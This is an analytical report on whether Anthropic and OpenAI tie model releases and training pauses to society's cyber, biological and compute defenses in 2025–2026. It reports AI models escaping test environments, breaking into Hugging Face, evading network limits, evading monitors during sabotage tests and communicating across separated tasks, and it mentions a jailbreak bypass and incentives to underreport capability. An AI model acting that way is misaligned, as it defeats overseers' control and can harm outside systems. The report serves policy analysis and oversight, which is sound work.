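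Anthropic based its reply on its safeguards and on marginal risk. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic's later tests supported this, since every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic added that defenders use this level of capability every day, which concerns the model's value to defenders rather than how well they had protected their systems.

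In the reported arguments, neither side mentioned how much vulnerable software people had patched. The omission is surprising because the damage from a bypass depends partly on how many exploitable flaws remain. The government could have argued that the backlog of unpatched flaws made even a narrow bypass dangerous. Anthropic could have replied that two months of Glasswing had made the most important targets harder to attack.

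The government lifted the order in two steps, citing safeguards and cooperation both times. On June 26 Lutnick restored Mythos 5 for a list of organizations after determining that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). By June 30 Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government removed the remaining controls. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Several outlets suggested that industry criticism and fear of foreign rivals had also softened the government's position, but officials didn't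 say so.

One of Anthropic's commitments, to take part in a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, directly concerned society's defenses. It was a promise to help improve those defenses in future, and neither side presented it as evidence that the defenses were already strong enough.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. None of these directly covers defenses, though defenses could affect a score indirectly, since well-patched targets might make a jailbreak harder to turn into an attack.

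The episode also shows that a government can override a developer's decision about when to release a model. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 ready, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, yet the public lost access until July 1. OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. If such reviews become routine, a developer that wants to move faster because defenses have improved will also have to persuade officials. Officials could also consider the state of defenses on their own initiative.

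### OpenAI's restricted models and Astra

OpenAI also gave defenders first access to a model with unusual cyber abilities, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chief executive Sam Altman said that a select group of trusted "cyber defenders" would get it first so that institutions could shore up their defenses (Hart, in *OpenAI's new security model is for 'critical cyber defenders' only*). As with Glasswing, weak defenses were a stated reason for deciding who got access first. That doesn't imply that the public would get the model once institutions had shored up their defenses.

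Restricted access then became a regular part of OpenAI's launches. Its Daybreak program gives vetted organizations specialized tools for finding vulnerabilities and detecting threats. In August, when OpenAI suspected that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability, the company wrote that such models should help defenders deal with vulnerabilities "before attackers do". This supports giving defenders early access, but it doesn't establish how secure the world should be before everyone else gets the model.

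OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. In the release document, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company wrote that Astra could attack many hardened targets largely on its own, using flaws that nobody had known about. Its grounds for release were all about the model and OpenAI's own protections:

- Astra was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
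- It respected security boundaries better, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.
- OpenAI would monitor all outside use in which the model operates tools.
- The company had isolated its internal systems more strictly and now required an alignment test before internal use.

One unfavorable result was that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI responded by citing its alignment tests and noting that the failures had mostly occurred when testers told the model to evade monitoring. It did not argue that patched software or prepared institutions could contain whatever the monitors missed, although that argument would have been natural here.

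The timing also makes outside defenses an unlikely reason for the release. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was slowing some training while it improved its safeguards, and it released Astra 16 days later. A company can change its own monitoring and access rules in that time, but hospitals, banks and software vendors could hardly have become much more secure.

Vetted defenders got Astra first. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reported that some cybersecurity customers would get access on launch day, and other paying customers later. A staggered launch can give defenders time to prepare, but it can also just spread out demand. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that subscribers were annoyed and that Altman apologized for the "messy rollout" within hours of the launch. Neither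 report mentions that wider access depended on defenders reaching a patching target.

OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools while acknowledging that this would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If weak defenses had been its overriding concern, it might have given the tools to every defender at once, or withheld Astra from the public until defenders had fixed more flaws. It chose instead to release the model with those tools restricted, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5.

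Society's defenses could still have influenced both companies' choices without any launch post showing it. If the world's important systems had been much harder to attack in 2026, Astra might have fallen short of the Critical level, and OpenAI would have required less of itself before the launch. The defenses would then have affected the release through the test results, even though OpenAI could truthfully have cited only its model's capabilities and the quality of its safeguards.

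### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 serious flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. An emergency like this could be a cleaner test of whether developers respond to society's defenses than a planned launch, because the defenses suddenly look worse for reasons unrelated to a developer's safeguards or revenue. A developer that tracked those defenses might postpone a model or tighten its cyber classifiers until website owners had installed the fixes. It might instead rush a stronger model to PHP's maintainers.

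The decisions about Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Astra all came before the PHP flaws, so they can't show whether any developer reacted to the flaws in either way. To show that one did, the developer would have to cite the flaws as a reason for changing a particular release. The strongest evidence would be a model held back in October and released once most of the affected websites were safe.

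## Biological and compute defenses in developers' stated reasons

A model that helps someone build a biological weapon does less harm in a society with good vaccines and early detection of outbreaks. Companies that make DNA to order also reduce the risk through DNA synthesis screening, which checks for customers who may be assembling something dangerous. A developer that tracked these defenses could relax its limits on biology as the defenses improved.

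A developer that adjusted its pace to society's defenses would so far have had few improvements to respond to. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that the United States had only just reached its first serious bipartisan bill to make DNA screening compulsory. It also reports continuing disruption from changes in federal funding. If developers didn't speed up, that is weaker evidence that their pace doesn't respond to defenses than it would be in a country that had just built a strong defense.

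| Decision or statement | Main reasons given | Outside defenses in those reasons | What the defenses supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Better results on weapons-related tests | None | Neither |
| OpenAI's preparations for stronger biology models, June 2025 | Coming models would probably reach the High threshold | DNA screening, pathogen detection and others | Neither: OpenAI wanted to strengthen them |
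| Open release of gpt-oss, August 2025 | Below the High threshold, and little better than existing open models | None | Neither |
| Anthropic's ranking of threats, February 2026 | Possible scale of the damage, weak defenses | Biological defenses in general, detection of chemical attacks | More caution on biology, less on chemistry |
| Biology limits on Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Significant help to skilled attackers | None | Neither |

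### Three decisions in 2025

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. It added classifiers to block help with biological weapons and tightened security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, and it wanted practice with the protections before they became essential. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, chief scientist Jared Kaplan said the company's modeling suggested that someone might be able to use such a model to make something like COVID.

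Screening and vaccines aren't among these reasons, but they may have affected the judgment behind them. Anthropic kept its attack scenarios private to avoid encouraging anyone, but disclosed that the processes involved are prone to failure and often have bottlenecks. Good DNA screening can create a bottleneck, so a staff member who trusted it might have rated the same model as less dangerous.

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach the High threshold in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes limited access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier to attackers, though not an absolute one. OpenAI proposed stronger DNA screening, earlier detection of new pathogens and infrastructure that can better withstand biological threats. One reason it gave was that other AI developers might not take the same precautions,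 which is a reason to build defenses whatever OpenAI does with its own models.

OpenAI relied on its own safeguards for its releases. It told Axios (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025) that its systems for catching misuse needed "near perfection". It could have accepted a lower standard if it had expected DNA suppliers to stop whatever its classifiers missed.

Outside defenses should matter most when a developer gives up control of a model. OpenAI did this in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add protections or withdraw access after such a release. Bernardi and colleagues had argued a year earlier that better societal adaptation could make open releases less dangerous, so the gpt-oss release was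 a natural occasion for OpenAI to cite such adaptation.

OpenAI instead tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to stop refusing harmful requests and then to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time. In biology, the resulting model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and lower on the others, and o3 was below the High threshold.

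The second reason for releasing gpt-oss was that similar models were already available. Wallace and colleagues compared it with three open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and concluded that it might add a small amount of biological capability. They had given extra training to their own model but not to the Chinese ones, so the true difference was probably smaller than they measured. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company would have no good way to intervene after releasing gpt-oss. The stated reasons for the release did not include the state of DNA screening.

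### Weak biological defenses as a reason for caution

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains the clearest example of a developer citing society's defenses in its reasoning. Anthropic argued that even a modest increase in the risk of a biological or chemical attack deserves high priority, especially because robust defenses against such attacks are harder to build than cyber defenses. It also found it "hard to envision" AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing the AI-assisted risks from entirely new weapons.

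Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a similar view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) doubted that society's political and technological systems were mature enough for the power that AI would soon bring. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that truly severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have "a strong advantage relative to defenders" and a catastrophe could be much worse.

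This is a form of sensitivity to society's defenses, because Anthropic would lose one of its stated reasons for being strict about biology if rapid vaccines and good surveillance removed the attackers' advantage. But a company that can hardly imagine defense winning is unlikely to relax its rules because of one new vaccine factory. Of the five conditions for risk compensation, the belief that defenses have become strong enough is the least likely to be met here.

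In the same document, however, Anthropic treats society's ability to detect an attack as a reason to worry less. It gave chemical weapons a lower priority than biological ones, partly because a chemical catastrophe would probably require many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to detect the campaign before it reached that scale. This affected how Anthropic ranked threats, and it reflected the nature of chemical weapons more than any improvement in detection. Still, it is the closest that either company comes in these documents to being less cautious because it expects others to limit the damage.

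### What a laboratory trial says about the danger

Developers usually measure biological danger by uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's chances compared with the tools they would otherwise have. In one of Anthropic's trials, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63 percent. The ratio of about 2.5 was slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic used as a warning level. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

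A good plan doesn't guarantee success in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of 153 novices doing real laboratory work. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The two results are compatible if novices fail mainly because they lack practical skill, which a chatbot may not be able to teach. Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree about how much this kind of skill matters.

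The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from those models, but it can't rule out a modest one. It provides little evidence about experts or the models of late 2026, and none about defenses such as vaccines and DNA screening, which are a separate part of the risk from uplift.

Suppose 20 groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. That adds an average of 0.4 attacks a year. If defenses stop half of all attacks before they do serious damage, the model adds 0.2 damaging attacks a year. But if the model doesn't improve the groups' chances, it adds none, regardless of the defenses. A company that believed its model gave no such help would have no reason to hold it back over biological risk, so better defenses would give the company no reason to speed up.

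Defenses should therefore influence a developer's decisions more as uplift grows. Defenses can also change how much uplift a model gives. If DNA screening stops nearly every novice at an early step, a model that helps only with later steps gives them very little uplift, but the same model could become dangerous if the screening got worse.

### The limits on Fable 5 and the judgment on Mythos 5.2

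In February 2026 Anthropic's classifiers targeted known weapons. The company hadn't extended them to all the work that might contribute to new ones, because that could slow useful medical research. By June it had reversed that choice and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it had concluded that the model could significantly help a malicious user and could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

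When Anthropic explained the limits in August, it focused on the model's abilities and on the difficulty of telling good uses from bad ones. Developing a live vaccine, for example, requires scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic also cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. It named no outside defense as a reason for either the limits or the launch, although its own broad block did bring the launch forward.

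Anthropic loosened the limits in the same announcement. It rewrote its classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Users could get more help with symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but Fable 5 still didn't handle virology, toxicology or molecular design.

If Anthropic had been responding to better DNA screening or vaccines, it would more likely have loosened the limits on virology, because those defenses make that work less dangerous. They don't affect whether someone should get help with a blood test. The pattern fits Anthropic's explanation that its classifier had become more precise. Anthropic kept biology safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, in September.

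Anthropic's formal thresholds did not alone determine which protections it added. In June the company judged that Mythos 5, the version of the model for vetted users, could help with known chemical and biological weapons but didn't cross the higher threshold for novel ones. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapon anyway.

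Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's assessment of the previous version focused on whether it could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. If Anthropic used similar tests for Mythos 5.2, better vaccines would have made little difference to the result. A defense could in principle affect Anthropic's conclusion, because the threshold covers weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and a vaccine that worked against any new virus would reduce that damage.

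### Do developers expect biodefense to buy them speed?

OpenAI has put its own resources into biological defenses. It announced a biodefense summit for July 2025, and in April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. A month later, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it began sponsoring access to the model for trusted developers of outbreak detection, screening and other protections. A developer could see this as an investment that lets it move faster.

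OpenAI's action plan from June 2026, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, comes close to making that connection. OpenAI wrote that "preparedness and progress are not opposing goals", and argued that good safeguards, thorough testing and a sound understanding of the risks make it possible to speed up beneficial uses responsibly. "Preparedness" is ambiguous here, because OpenAI uses the word both for society's readiness for a pandemic and for its own safety framework. But the measures that OpenAI credits with allowing faster use are evaluations, access controls, monitoring and work with experts, which are mostly developer safeguards. Vaccines and clean-air technology appear elsewhere in the plan, as benefits that AI could help to deliver.

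The plan also proposes to judge OpenAI's work by results such as earlier warnings and more effective treatments, but it does not tie any release to those results. It contains no promise, for example, of wider access to GPT-Rosalind once hospitals can detect a new virus within a certain number of days. Access depends on whether an institution has a suitable mission, expertise and safeguards, and OpenAI can withdraw it as circumstances change.

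OpenAI has other motives for this spending. It wants defenders to have strong tools before less responsible groups can use similar ones for harm, and in 2025 it predicted that safety and security would become sectors where investors could make money. Either motive would be enough to explain the program. OpenAI may well also privately hope that stronger defenses will eventually justify looser limits, but it hasn't tied its biodefense work to a faster release in these documents.

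### Chip controls and the room to go slower

US restrictions on selling China the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, are a different kind of defense. Amodei calls these controls a major contributor to America's lead in AI and wants democracies to work together to expand and tighten them.

A larger lead can let a developer spend more time on safety without falling behind. Suppose an American company wants to do six months of safety work before it trains its next model, and its closest Chinese rival is four months behind. If the company pauses, the rival will pass it and lead for two months. If chip controls widen the gap to ten months, the company can finish the work and still be four months ahead. The defense then gives the company a reason to slow down, which is the reverse of risk compensation.

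The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Doubling the spread of capabilities leads its two bitter rivals to take all of the possible precautions instead of half, because skipping a safety step is less likely to decide who wins. The teams in that version don't know who is ahead, so it only roughly resembles a world in which controls hold back one particular side. Anthropic's conditional commitment to delay its most capable models while it has a clear lead follows a similar logic.

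The weakness is that a company ten months ahead of China may be only two weeks ahead of an American competitor. Rules that apply to every company in the country could solve this. Amodei proposes requiring outside testing of the most powerful models and giving the government power to block dangerous ones. If such rules slowed all American developers at once, chip controls would limit how much ground they lost to China. But Amodei presents the two policies separately in the essay and doesn't argue there that chip controls justify a slower pace.

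Amodei's account of the stakes could easily support the opposite conclusion, that American companies should use the time gained from chip controls to extend their lead. He writes that a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen, and he uses this to argue that democracies must stay ahead. But if a longer lead brings that much more military power, every month spent on safety work gives up some of that advantage, even when nobody is about to catch up.

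The disagreement depends largely on the purpose of a lead. The company in the example has several months to spare if it only wants to avoid being overtaken, but none if it wants to be as far ahead as possible. The danger from the leader's own AI also matters, since a three-year advantage is worth much less to a country that has an AI disaster at home. Jackson argues that a nation able to absorb accidents could overtake the one that built advanced AI first, which is another reason to doubt that a bigger lead is always better.

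When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had found large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities to train competing models in authoritarian countries. Rivals who can learn from a released model need fewer chips to catch up. Together, chip controls and fear of copying could therefore lead a company to restrict and slow its releases to protect its lead, while it continues training at full speed.

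Export controls have already slowed one developer, Anthropic. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same kind of legal power as chip export controls, but it restricted the models themselves, even for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government imposed this restriction on the leading company, so it isn't evidence that a company slows down when its rivals have fewer chips.

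There is little evidence of that kind. Neither company cited chip controls as a reason for its decisions about Opus 4, gpt-oss or Fable 5. The best argument for an effect is indirect and comes from gpt-oss. OpenAI justified that release partly by pointing to Chinese open models that were nearly as capable in biology. If tighter chip controls had prevented Chinese companies from building those models, gpt-oss would have been a much bigger advance over the models anyone could already download, and OpenAI would have had a weaker case for releasing it.

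## The training slowdowns and pacing proposals of 2026

Slowing training sets a company back more than delaying a release does, because it also delays every later model. It is therefore better evidence that concern about harm can make a developer slow down. OpenAI slowed its training twice between July and October 2026, and each time it explained what it was waiting for. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also began to argue that the whole industry should slow down.

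### OpenAI's two pauses

The first slowdown followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one to decide which could restart.

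While that work was going on, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so this was a separate reason for concern. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. (Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April for much the same reason, but that decision concerned its release.)

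In the same period, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. While its largest planned run stayed on hold, the company used smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked.

Some of those safeguards continue to use computing power after a pause ends. OpenAI now runs detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It estimated that this takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating it. If a training run uses 100 units of computing power on a model's attempts at tasks, monitoring them takes about 20 more, so a company with a fixed supply of chips would have to cut the attempts by a sixth to make room.

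The second pause began on September 20, after a research model got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside the company. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Although OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, it paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its newest generation of models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services ran normally. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

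OpenAI also decided never to restart the training run involved, although the run's rewards had already penalized this kind of escape. It planned a new run with more alignment measures and warned that it might pause again.

During the pause, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

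Much less is public about training at Anthropic. 北京商报 reported that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes. It then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training.

### What OpenAI was waiting for

The conditions that OpenAI gave for going ahead are the best guide to what was holding it back.

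| What OpenAI held back | Stated condition for going ahead | Developer safeguard or societal defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs stopped after the Hugging Face incident | Stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems | Developer safeguard |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Hardened, tested research environments and wider monitoring | Developer safeguard |
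| The largest planned run | Evidence from smaller runs that the models were aligned and the safeguards worked | Developer safeguard |
| Training and evaluation in September | Confidence that it had "additional safeguards" | Developer safeguard |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A better balance between persistence and unauthorized behavior | Developer safeguard |

The work OpenAI described afterwards was of the same kind. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline training environment and an exercise in which the company's strongest models attacked its containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, as 日本時事新聞 reported, and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects a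 model online. It can also stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI could do all of this on its own, which helps explain why the September pause could end after 11 days. If the company had promised to wait until firms like Hugging Face were much harder to break into, the pause would probably have lasted months, and faster security improvements at those firms would have shortened it.

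Outside defenses could have affected OpenAI's pace without anyone citing them. Suppose Hugging Face had been so well protected that the models' attack failed and nobody noticed the attempt. OpenAI might not have learned how weak its containment was, and might have gone on training at full speed. The company would then have moved faster because someone else was better defended, though this wouldn't be risk compensation in the strict sense, because nobody would have decided to take more risk. Defenders can prevent this if they detect failed attacks and report them to the developer. Good internal monitoring also makes it less likely, and in September OpenAI's own systems raised the alarm.

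### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted more than pauses by single companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. This approach, called pacing, doesn't require anyone to stop training.

People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about how AI can go wrong. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels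 could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

By this argument, slowing down is most useful during the fairly narrow period when models are capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways but can't yet cause a catastrophe. The argument also shows that he gave little weight to society's defenses when he judged the earlier proposals. Alignment researchers may have had little to study in 2023, but hospitals could have used an extra year to replace old software, and governments to set up DNA screening.

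Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI was getting better at helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

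That forecast does depend on society's defenses, because agents can only hijack computers that have exploitable weaknesses. If software makers fixed enough of these weaknesses, such a takeover would become possible later, which would weaken one of Amodei's reasons for urgency and might make him more willing to go fast. His first concern would remain, because patching software doesn't help people understand systems that AI is designing at increasing speed.

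He gives public deliberation a smaller role. He writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would leave more time for the necessary debate, but he doesn't make the debate's outcome a condition for speeding up again.

His plan has three steps. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether companies kept their safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

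In the sequel, published in November, Amodei rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He cited the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

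### Limits tied to how well a model predicts text

A shared limit needs a measure that rival companies can all use. OpenAI has suggested pretraining loss or perplexity. During pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. If the model assigns the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of that average.

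For example, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gives the correct token a probability of one in three has a loss of 1.10 and a perplexity of 3.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org, describes an OpenAI post by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where to set the thresholds and how a company would pass the checks, but proposed using perplexity alongside other tests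 to judge when a model had reached a threshold.

Under such a rule, companies might agree that nobody may train a model below a perplexity of 3 on a certain collection of text before passing the monitoring check. Perplexity is useful here because it changes gradually as a model improves, and a company can calculate it early, before the model has learned to use tools or a product team has built anything around it.

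A perplexity limit would also have serious problems. Perplexity depends on the text, so companies would all need to use the same test material and keep it out of their training data. Developers normally try to get the best score they can, but a company that wanted to stay within the limit would have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is.

More importantly, a model can gain dangerous abilities without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make it much better at hacking, and OpenAI paused that stage of training in August. A limit on pretraining loss alone would not have restricted it. OpenAI would have to detect such gains with its other tests, so perplexity could serve as an early warning but couldn't be used to determine whether a model is safe to develop further.

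OpenAI wants the proposed limits to evolve as confidence in safety improves and as human capabilities grow. If people outside the company became better at overseeing AI or coping with its effects, the limits could rise and developers could train stronger models. That would explicitly link a faster pace to progress in society. But "human capabilities" is a vague phrase that might not include vaccines or patched software, and OpenAI hasn't explained how anyone would measure these capabilities.

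### Do developers know how much risk they are taking?

A developer can only adjust to risk as it perceives it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic in 2026, and its assessments are a rare check on how well the company understood its own position.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

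The figure of two is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Many of the tasks also have clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. However, METR relied on stronger evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

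Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was close to METR's, but its public description was more reassuring than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described the speedup as large but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

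The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters under Anthropic's safety policy, although it is trivial for studying the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets one of its thresholds if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic's conditional commitments to delay highly capable models depend on its threshold for automated research, so a small difference in a very uncertain estimate could affect whether they apply.

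In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

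None of this suggests that Anthropic's leaders were badly wrong about their own speed, but people outside the company had more to learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

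METR was more worried about how Anthropic judged the danger from misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of such models causing a catastrophe was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

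This was a fairly light review of a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. The reasoning still matters because a company that is safe mainly because its models are limited loses that protection as the models improve, and METR thinks they are improving about twice as fast as they used to. Such a company could continue development for too long if it credited its safeguards instead.

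METR didn't test whether Anthropic judges society's defenses accurately. Judging those defenses is probably harder than judging its own models, because the company has detailed logs of its training runs but nothing similar for the world's hospitals and power companies. A developer that can't be sure its own monitoring works should have little confidence in a precise estimate of how much damage outsiders could contain.

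### Objections to the pledges

Some critics think the pauses were commercially convenient. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with rivals just as OpenAI was running short of computing capacity. Heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A training pause might free some chips for paying customers, so OpenAI could ease the shortage while looking responsible.

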